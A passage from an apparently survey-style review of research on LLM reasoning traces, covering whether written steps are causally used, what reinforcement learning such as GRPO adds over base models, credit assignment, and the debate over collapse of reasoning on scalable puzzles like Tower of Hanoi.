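Models trained on swapped traces solved 82% of the problems in the familiar range, a result Puduppully and colleagues emphasise, but models with no trace solved 88%, so the swapped traces didn't help. On the longer problems, both kinds of model did little better than a program that always answers zero, which would score about 15%. Models needed meaningful traces once the calculation became long, which fits the theory that written steps help by storing intermediate results.

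A trace can still be useful when parts of it are nonsense. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did not hurt performance, probably because the earliest steps are often simple enough for the model to redo. Scrambling 30% hurt performance a lot on long problems, but the models still did much better than models with no trace.

Even models trained only on correct traces sometimes reached the right answer through an invalid one. This happened in 0.5% of correct answers on problems with 15 operations and 31.6% on those with 23. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations used a wrong quantity in at least one step, and nearly all the rest were in a form the checking program couldn't read. Some of these traces may be almost right. For example, if two quantities both equal 21, using the wrong one makes the trace invalid but doesn't change the answer.

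Both studies show that a correct answer is weak evidence of a correct trace. They used very small models with artificial traces, so neither shows how a large reasoning model uses its own traces. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) argues more broadly against reading traces as a model's thoughts, or their length as a measure of its effort.

### Steps that the answer depends on

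Other experiments test directly whether a model uses a particular step. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3 models questions that required following a chain of two to six facts about invented names. The models wrote down the name they reached at each step.

The researchers then changed one fact so that a step led to a different name, and recorded the model's internal activations as it wrote that name. They copied these activations into the original run without changing its text. If the model uses the step, its answer should switch to the one the changed fact implies. With Qwen3-4B, the answer switched in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they put the same activations at a random position. The steps therefore carried specific information that the model used later.

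The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its steps less as the chains grew longer. Its answer switched in 68% of cases with two facts and 30% with six. Editing the written name, a more common test, changed both models' answers more often than copying the activations did, so text edits may overstate how much a model relies on a step.

In longer, more natural traces, many steps have little effect. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the numbers in each step and in the steps before it, then measured how much the model's confidence in its answer changed. On a set of mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 had almost no effect. Some of the ineffective steps in the models they tested were self-checks. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when they removed the least influential half of its steps, but quickly lost accuracy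 when they removed the most influential ones.

Testing a reasoning step by deleting or changing it can underestimate its importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that changes to a single step rarely have much effect, even if the step is important, because the model can recover the information from other steps.

Much of the ineffective text comes after the model has settled on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces off after each sentence and made the model answer. In most traces, a single sentence sharply raised the model's confidence in its final answer. On average, this happened 13–23% of the way through the trace for Gemma 4 and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the benchmark. The models often went on to question and recheck the answer without changing it.

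When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers before this jump, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they altered 20% of the numbers after it. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because traces with later changes still contained the whole original solution, while those with earlier changes ended at the jump, leaving the model no later text that might correct the errors.

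Late checking may still be useful despite these results. If a check finds an error and changes the answer, the jump to the final answer comes at or after that check, so most checks after the jump are ones that found nothing to correct. Those checks added nothing, but that was only clear once they were done.

How much of a trace matters also depends on how difficult the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from their internal activations. On questions that mostly test recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start of the trace, long before it appeared in the text. Stopping the model once a classifier was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens with similar accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, the predictions started near chance and improved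 as the trace went on, and stopping early saved at most 30%. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost exclusively in responses where the predicted answer shifted substantially, which suggests that they usually reflect real uncertainty.

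## What reinforcement learning contributes

Standard models can also write out their reasoning, and some check their work and backtrack even before any reinforcement learning. Reasoning models still do better on long tasks. Most of the evidence suggests that their training makes them use their existing abilities more reliably. Researchers dispute whether it also adds new abilities, but greater reliability alone can turn near-certain failure on a long task into frequent success.

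### Training on checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes a model's successful attempts more likely, then repeats the process with new attempts from the updated model.

One widely used method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt with the others at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward r_i, its advantage is:

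$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the right answer is 42, and four attempts end in 42, 40, 36 and 40. Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the right attempt and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones.

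| Right attempts | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 4 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. When all four attempts get the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

GRPO also limits the size of each update. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The update tries to maximise the average, over all tokens, of:

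$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and a token in a correct attempt had a 10% probability, raising that probability above 12% adds nothing more to the training objective. This keeps a few lucky attempts from changing the model too much at once.

### Do base models already have the solutions?

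The main dispute is about what reinforcement learning changes in the base model, the model as it was before this training. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their trained versions using pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

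Suppose training makes one problem much easier for the model but removes a rare solution to another:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better than the base model with one attempt but far worse with 256. Yue and colleagues found milder versions of this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in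 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Researchers read the working for 25 school mathematics problems that a base model rarely solved, and found at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of them. A wrong program is also unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes existing solutions more likely but adds no fundamentally new ones. They also measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, and found that these were among the answers the base model was most likely to write. That check used only two problems. The pass@k results are much broader, but they come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of training. They don't rule out new abilities in models that companies train for far longer on far more problems.

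By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's reasoning traces, a method called distillation, beat its base model at every number of attempts. A model can therefore learn new solutions from examples, even if reinforcement learning rarely finds them.

### Why coverage falls

Later studies accept that pass@k often falls at high k but disagree about what that means. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems the base model solves only occasionally. If a model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight attempts will all fail 85% of the time. Training can therefore settle on a wrong approach before the right one earns a reward.

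Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that the fall in pass@256 hides some real gains. If one of eight training attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it narrows the range of solutions the model tries. In their main run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training problems raised average pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

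They also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since a model with a constant 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Stronger support comes from an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a method that penalises wrong answers even when there is no right one to compare them with. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. With no successes to copy, the model must have improved by becoming less likely to repeat its failures.

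Their full method, which concentrates training on such problems, mostly preserved the base model's range instead of extending it. The trained model's pass@256 was within half a percentage point of the base model's on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

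### When reliability becomes a new ability

The dispute also depends on what counts as a new ability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations in four invented systems of algebra, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. One system adds triples of letters by their positions in the alphabet, so that A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B.

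Before training, the models failed some chains in all 128 attempts. After training on single operations alone, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. Wang and colleagues attribute this improvement to the way errors compound. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the chain with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, the probability rises to 0.7⁵, or 17%.

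They call this a new ability, but it might not be one by the standard of Yue and colleagues. A model with a 0.24% success rate would probably fail 128 attempts in a row but almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000. Most of the starting models had also already had instruction training, so the experiment doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning adds to a purely pretrained model.

Whether reinforcement learning adds new solution methods or makes existing ones more reliable matters less on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 1,000 dependent steps about once in 23,000 attempts, while a model with 99.9% accuracy succeeds 37% of the time. Both models have the same skills, and their pass@k scores would converge if k were large enough. But running a week-long software project 23,000 times is impractical, and an itinerary has no answer key for picking out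 the one good plan. Reinforcement learning could therefore produce a wide performance gap on long tasks without adding new solution methods.

Models can become more reliable on average yet get worse at some operations they had previously done well. Wang and colleagues found this in Llama and Gemma models, but mostly not in Qwen models.

### Learning when to use a skill

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, looked inside base and reasoning models for the difference between them. They used the model's internal activity to group the sentences in reasoning traces into 5 to 15 types, which correspond to behaviours such as checking a result. For each type, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that can be added to a base model's activations to make it more likely to behave that way.

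They then built a hybrid in which the base model generated the text while the reasoning model ran alongside it. When the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, for three pairs of 32-billion-parameter models.

| Training of the reasoning model | Base model | Steered base model | Reasoning model | Share of the gap closed |
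|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Steering closed an average of 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, across four sizes and three benchmarks. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, although their figures for the same three benchmarks average about 8%. The hybrid steered only about 5–12% of tokens in the reinforcement learning pairs. Steering with random vectors made the base model worse, so the specific behaviours mattered.

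Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation adds or changes the behaviours themselves. This agrees with the contrast Yue and colleagues found. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic, where training changed what models wrote but not how they represented errors internally.

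The 76% probably overstates how much reasoning the base models already had. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion one on both school and competition mathematics, which suggests that something other than mathematical ability, such as answer format, held it back. Steering may have fixed some of that problem too. The hybrid also needs the reasoning model for every token, so it doesn't show that a base model could reason this well alone.

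Knowing when to use a skill is also a large part of what a long task requires. A model that can check a budget but doesn't do so before booking may still overspend. However, the tests used only mathematics problems with answers of up to 2,048 tokens, far shorter than the traces for long plans. In addition, many leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, combine reinforcement learning with training on examples, and steering closed much less of the gap for the one model in the study trained both ways.

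### HeroBench's repeated-attempt test

Anokhin and colleagues suggest that Yue and colleagues' conclusion may not hold for planning. They gave two Qwen3 models many attempts at easy HeroBench tasks, in which a hero must obtain the right equipment.

| Model | Difficulty level | Attempts | Solved at least once | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 1 | 200 | 45% | 11.8% |
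| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 1 | 10 | 65% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 2 | 200 | 30% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 2 | 10 | 75% | 20.0% |

Anokhin and colleagues call the weaker versions "base models" in their text, but they label the results as a comparison of thinking and non-thinking models. Elsewhere they use the same names for the released hybrid models with thinking turned off. The test therefore almost certainly compares two modes of the same trained weights and includes no pretrained model, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning added solutions that the pretrained models lacked.

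It does show that many short attempts are a poor substitute for thinking on these tasks. Based on average response lengths across all levels, 200 attempts without thinking used about five times as many tokens as ten attempts with thinking. If Qwen3-8B had an 11.8% chance of solving each level 1 task, 200 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. It solved fewer than half, so its chance per attempt on the others must have been close to zero. With 20 tasks per level, the gap was four tasks for the smaller model and nine for the larger one.

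A fair test of the dispute would allow the same large number of attempts for each of three models: the pretrained model, the trained model with thinking off, and the trained model with thinking on.

### Training on chained problems

Most reinforcement learning uses separate problems, which may not prepare a model for long tasks. *R-HORIZON* (2025) describes a way to chain existing problems together. Suppose the answer to the first problem is 12, and the second is to find the area of a rectangle with sides 30 and 7. The chained version replaces 30 with x and defines x as the first answer plus 18. A wrong first answer then makes the second wrong too, and a chain counts as solved only if every answer is right.

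If models solved each problem in a chain as reliably as they solve single problems, their success rate on the whole chain would be roughly the single-problem score raised to the power of the chain's length. The table compares that estimate with the results.

| Model and problems | Single problem | Chain length | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2025 | 87.3% | 5 | 51% | 24.6% |
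| Qwen3-235B with thinking, AIME 2025 | 92.3% | 5 | 67% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3-235B with thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.7% | 5 | 72% | 69.2% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B, MATH-500 | 93.6% | 16 | 35% | 0% |

Three of the four results fall far below the estimate. The models rarely went wrong when carrying a number from one problem to the next. They more often made mistakes within a problem or stopped before answering all the problems. When they rechecked their work, they usually checked only the current problem.

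The researchers then trained the distilled 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on either single problems or chains. By default, the reward depended only on the last answer.

| Training | MATH-500, single | MATH-500, chains of 8 | AIME 2024, single | AIME 2024, chains of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 11.8% | 48.3% | 16.4% |
| Single problems | 95.6% | 8.4% | 57.9% | 16.7% |
| Chains of 2 | 95.4% | 21.4% | 65.4% | 34.1% |
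| Chains of 4 | 94.6% | 50.6% | 62.9% | 34.8% |

Training on single problems made the model better at single problems but hardly changed its scores on chains of problems. A model trained on chains of four was slightly less accurate on single MATH-500 problems than one trained on single problems, but it solved six times as many chains of eight. Greater accuracy on single problems therefore can't explain the improvement on chains. The chain-trained model also wrote shorter answers, divided its tokens more evenly among the problems and looked back further when checking. Reinforcement learning can apparently teach a model to manage a long piece of work, provided that the training tasks are long.

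Each chain also contains more problems than an ordinary training example, so extra practice may explain some of the gain. Chains train sustained execution but require no planning or choice between options, because the order is fixed and each problem affects the next through a single number.

### One reward for a long trace

In GRPO, every token of an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose a model writes 5,000 tokens of working and fails because of a single mistake at token 3,000. The update makes the mistake less likely, but also the 2,999 good tokens before it. If another attempt spends 1,000 tokens on a dead end and then succeeds, the update reinforces the dead end too. Working out which steps helped or hurt the result is known as the credit assignment problem.

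Comparing many attempts eventually separates good steps from bad ones, because good steps appear more often in successful attempts. But this takes more data as traces get longer. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) located the first error in each of 100 failed traces by hand and found that its position varied widely. A model also gets no feedback until it has finished the whole trace.

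Successes can also be too rare to learn from. With a step accuracy of 95%, a model almost never completes 200 dependent steps, so all eight attempts in a group nearly always receive zero reward and the model learns nothing from GRPO. With 99%, about two thirds of such groups contain at least one success. Reinforcement learning on long tasks therefore works best once a model is already fairly reliable. *R-HORIZON* dealt with this by training only on chains that the model was expected to solve more than a quarter of the time.

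### Separating planning from execution

Xiong and colleagues divide the work between a planner and an executor. The planner writes a short description of the next step, such as "check whether the total fits the budget". The executor, which is the main model, writes the detailed working. A small third model summarises the result, which the planner uses to decide what to do next. The planner is a light add-on to the main model, and its text is only 10–20% as long as the executor's, so training it spreads credit over far fewer tokens.

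Researchers also replace the single final reward with feedback on individual steps. From the same point in a reasoning trace, the system generates two possible next steps, continues from each several times and estimates how often the continuations reach the right answer. Suppose 60% succeed after step A and 30% after step B. The difference in the logarithms, ln(0.6 / 0.3) = 0.69, exceeds the researchers' threshold of 0.4, so training makes A more likely relative to B. The method needs no person or separate model to judge whether a step is correct. But it uses only eight continuations per step, so the worse step will sometimes score higher by chance.

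The table shows average accuracy on four sets of mathematics, science and logic problems, with the same amount of training data for every method.

| Model | GRPO | Executor only, feedback on steps | Planner and executor, feedback on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.4% | 47.8% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 59.9% | 60.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 59.1% | 66.1% |

Step-level feedback alone did no better than GRPO, and outperformed it only when combined with the planner. The planner also needed this feedback. With Llama, the two-part system scored only 55.3% when it learned from comparisons of whole answers instead. Finer feedback may therefore be most useful when the model explicitly chooses its next step.

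Some of the benefit remains without the planner. When Xiong and colleagues turned it off in the trained 1.5-billion-parameter system, average accuracy on the two mathematics sets fell from 58.7% to 55.7%, still above the 53.7% that GRPO reached. The full system also lost accuracy more slowly than the other methods when the prompt contained several problems. However, the largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, and none of the tests required planning around a shared budget or timetable, where a separate planner might help most.

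## Where longer reasoning stops helping

Longer reasoning doesn't improve every answer. It uses more computation on the easiest puzzles without raising accuracy, and reasoning models fail as completely as standard models on the hardest ones. Researchers disagree about what causes this failure. Small errors that compound over long solutions explain much of it, but not all. Additional reasoning also sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

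### Puzzles of adjustable size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models on four puzzles whose difficulty depends on a single number, such as the number of discs in Tower of Hanoi. A simulator checked every move, and one illegal move failed the whole solution.

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | move n discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | about 8 discs (255 moves) |
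| Checker Jumping | swap n red and n blue checkers along a row with one empty cell, moving only forwards | (n + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 moves for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocksworld | restack n blocks in a new order | grows roughly in proportion to n | about 30 blocks |

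The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and between DeepSeek-R1 and the standard model DeepSeek-V3. Each model tried each puzzle size 25 times, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

Shojaee and colleagues found that standard models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds of model scored zero on large ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers gave both kinds an equal number of tokens, which allowed the standard models more attempts.

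In its reasoning traces for small puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, a pattern known as overthinking. On medium-sized puzzles, correct solutions mostly came late in the trace, and on large ones they never appeared.

The traces grew longer with puzzle size at first but, more surprisingly, got shorter as accuracy approached zero, although the models had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret it as a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) suggests that the models may instead implicitly recognise that they can't finish and reduce their effort. Neither explanation shows that more reasoning would have helped, because the researchers did not make the models continue.

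### Output limits, impossible puzzles and missing tools

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that flaws in the tests caused the apparent collapse. One flaw was the output limit. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 13-disc solution needs about 82,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. Lawsen also cited a model that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long".

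However, the models failed at eight discs, where the full solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. In their revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues also report that the first wrong move in an eight-disc solution typically came around move 40 or 50. A model that stops early to save space should still get the moves it lists right. Output limits therefore can't explain the main result. They did affect the largest puzzles, and the revised paper leaves out those with more than 12 discs.

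Lawsen was right that some of the original River Crossing tests, those with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, have no solution. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a puzzle with n pairs and a boat for k people is solvable only if k is at least 4 or n is at most 2k − 1, so at most five pairs can cross with a boat for three. The revised paper omits the impossible puzzles. Its conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves with a boat for two.

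Lawsen also pointed out that the Blocksworld prompt required the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a merely valid one. The prompt printed in the revised paper requires only a solution.

The other main objection is that the models had no tools. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the 15-disc solution, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) reports results for River Crossing with and without tools. Without tools, the reasoning model o4-mini failed with five pairs and sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, switching to a working plan after its first one failed in simulation. The standard model GPT-4o had the same tools but ran a flawed plan and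 did not detect the invalid result.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure, because programs for these puzzles are probably common in training data. That is a fair answer for the Tower of Hanoi, whose program is a textbook exercise. It is less convincing for River Crossing, which o4-mini solved by testing a plan and replacing it, although this was a single demonstration. The results with tools matter more to anyone deciding whether to use a model for real work.

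### Execution or reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues also gave the models algorithms for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but the models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues see this as a failure to follow logical steps, while Khan and colleagues, like Sinha and colleagues, see it as a failure of execution.

The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, so a model that already knew the procedure would gain nothing from seeing it again. The Checker Jumping algorithm, however, is a search that tries each legal move and backs out of dead ends. A model following it still has to search, so a failure doesn't show that the model can't carry out a known solution.

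For the Tower of Hanoi, compounding errors can produce a sharp collapse without any change in how the model reasons. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disc attempts. If every move were equally reliable, that would imply a step accuracy of about 99.3%, which gives these success rates at other sizes:

| Discs | Moves | Success at 99.3% step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
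| 8 | 255 | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, so the success rate falls from two in three to almost zero within four extra discs. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this explanation by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs labelled in random order so that the models could not recite a memorised solution. Accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors accumulate.

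Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by making DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token. The model then failed every eight-disc puzzle, doing worse than it did with random sampling. The test shows that unlucky token choices aren't the main problem. But the most probable token can also be wrong, so errors can still compound without random sampling.

Two of their results are harder to explain by compounding. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. The shortest 12-disc solution begins with all 1,023 moves of the 10-disc solution, so something about the larger puzzle made Claude less reliable on the same moves.

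Claude solved five-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, almost perfectly, but in River Crossing it made its first mistake around move 4 of 11. An error rate below 1% per move couldn't cause that. At each crossing, the model has to choose passengers so that both banks and the boat stay safe, and many safe choices don't lead to a solution. The failure looks more like poor search or constraint checking than unreliable execution. Shojaee and colleagues also suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of this puzzle in training.

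### The same puzzles in 2026

Newer models can handle larger puzzles, but their accuracy still collapses when the puzzles get large enough. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle, such as the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%, at a size that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably make answers more accurate.

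Utsho and colleagues argue that a model with genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so an abrupt drop is evidence of brittle shortcuts. Their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi undermines this argument because it raises step accuracy to the power of 2ⁿ − 1, where n is the number of disks. This produces an abrupt drop even when the model follows the right algorithm. They also did not raise the token limit for larger puzzles, so the model may have run out of tokens before finishing some of the hardest solutions.

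Pushkin and Abbé tested o4-mini move by move on Checker Jumping and gave it the strategy. Most of its errors came after it had chosen the right move. When it wrote out the new board, it often left one checker out of a long row of the same colour. In the Tower of Hanoi, where every disc has its own number, most of its errors were wrong moves.

The researchers reduced these failures by having the model look ahead. When repeated answers for a move disagree, the model writes out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it. The software then settles the disputed move by vote. GPT-5.2 got one difficult move right half the time when it started from that move, but every time when it started two moves earlier. A little extra reasoning can therefore correct errors that voting on isolated moves can't.

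With this method, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. Voting without the lookahead solved none. Each solution used about 43 million tokens, compared with about 2 million for plain voting. For the Tower of Hanoi, voting on single moves was enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used it for a 20-disc puzzle, which takes just over a million moves. Models can therefore produce long solutions when software divides up the work, but these methods don't test whether a model can find the strategy itself.

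### Sokoban in a corridor

Ordinary Sokoban requires both long plans and difficult choices, because a badly placed box can block the rest of the puzzle. *SokoBench* removes the choices by making each map a corridor one cell wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The player only has to keep moving in one direction until the box reaches the goal.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-mini (listed as GPT-5 in the description of the setup) on corridors of 5 to 100 cells, in four orientations. Accuracy fell consistently once solutions needed more than about 25 moves, and all the models failed on the longest corridors. One exception was an odd peak in GPT-5-mini's accuracy at around 50 cells, which the researchers think may reflect memorisation.

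The task behind the 25-move threshold requires almost no planning. The model has to count the cells, which appear as a run of identical characters, and write the matching number of moves. The study describes the threshold as a constraint on forward planning, but it also identifies counting as the main source of errors. Reasoning models have written valid plans of several hundred steps in competition domains, so 25 moves is not a general limit on planning.

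Tools helped only modestly. GPT-5-mini was the only model tested that could use them properly. It described each corridor in PDDL, a planning language, and passed the description to a classical planner. Syntax errors caused only seven of 320 runs to fail. More often, GPT-5-mini miscounted the cells, so the planner correctly solved a corridor of the wrong length.

*SokoBench* did not reproduce the drop in effort that Shojaee and colleagues found. Reasoning traces kept growing as the corridors got longer, for both right and wrong answers. In the longer corridors, the models often repeated the same move or thought until they reached the 32,768-token limit. The drop therefore depends on the model or the task, which makes it weaker evidence of a fundamental limit.

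### How extra reasoning can lower accuracy

A model reads its own trace as it writes, so a later step can build on an earlier mistake. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, use this idea to estimate the longest useful chain of reasoning. In their account, each step adds random error with variance σ², and any existing error grows by a factor of e^λ per step. The reasoning fails once the total variance exceeds a tolerance Ψ, after about N* steps:

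$$N^* = \frac{\ln\big(1+(e^{2\lambda}-1)\,\Psi/\sigma^2\big)}{2\lambda}$$

If λ is 0.1, σ² is 0.01 and Ψ is 1, the limit is about 16 steps. Halving the variance added at each step raises the limit only to 19, because old errors keep growing. If λ is close to zero, old errors persist without growing. The limit is then 100 steps, and halving the variance added at each step doubles it. If λ is −0.1, the model shrinks its errors by about 10% per step, so the total never reaches the tolerance and there is no limit.

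Whether such a limit exists therefore depends on whether errors grow or shrink. Li and colleagues assume that errors grow, which they consider typical of complex tasks. But reasoning models can catch some of their own mistakes, and Qwen3 with thinking on did not self-condition in the running-sum test. The formula may describe only some tasks well.

One set of experiments varied the amount of computation spent on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad math problems. Seven models, from a 7-billion-parameter model to o1-mini, received either more parallel attempts to vote over or a deeper tree search. In both cases, accuracy rose and then fell. This is better evidence than comparing answers that happened to be long or short, because the researchers set the amount of computation. However, the experiments tested search procedures around the models, so they don't show what happens when a reasoning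 model writes a longer trace.

Li and colleagues' remedy, Halo, tracks how widely the model's attention spreads over earlier text, as a sign of uncertainty. When the total passes a threshold, the model summarises its progress, discards the old reasoning and continues from the summary. On Omni-MATH, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 12.5% with chain-of-thought prompting and 42.7% with Halo. A method that trains models to write shorter reasoning scored 40.2% with about a third fewer tokens than Halo. These gains are hard to trust because the paper elsewhere reports a score of 76.8% on the same benchmark for a closely related Llama model of the same size, using chain-of-thought prompting alone.

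Extra reasoning can also lead a model away from a right answer. Li and colleagues give the example of David, who has five apples, eats two and buys a box that can hold ten. A short chain of reasoning gives the right answer, three, but a longer one introduces an error and gives a wrong number. A model might, for instance, consider whether the box came with apples in it. Overthinking doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. On small puzzles, Claude explored wrong solutions after finding the right one, but when it still returned to the right answer, the extra reasoning mostly wasted tokens.

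Sometimes the model stops making progress altogether. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) describes a trace about an 18-disc Tower of Hanoi in which the number of moves each disc makes must follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on). The model recalled that the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but then kept repeating the same speculation about the rules. The required moves add up to only 6,764, while 18 discs need at least 262,143, so the task is impossible. The model could have established this by applying the formula it had already written, without a longer trace.

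An agent can waste reasoning on questions it could settle by acting. In Khan and colleagues' study, o4-mini wrote long, flawed arguments about River Crossing when it had no tools, but with tools it corrected its plan after a simulation showed that the plan failed. In *SWE-Test*, feedback from the environment helped an agent more than higher reasoning effort did, but higher effort still helped once the agent had feedback, so agents should test early rather than reason less.

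### Random and systematic errors

The best remedy depends on whether a model's errors are random or systematic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) provides a way to measure this. It divides a model's error into bias, which is the error of its average or most common answer, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another. The share due to variance is called error-incoherence:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{total variance}}{\text{total error}}$$

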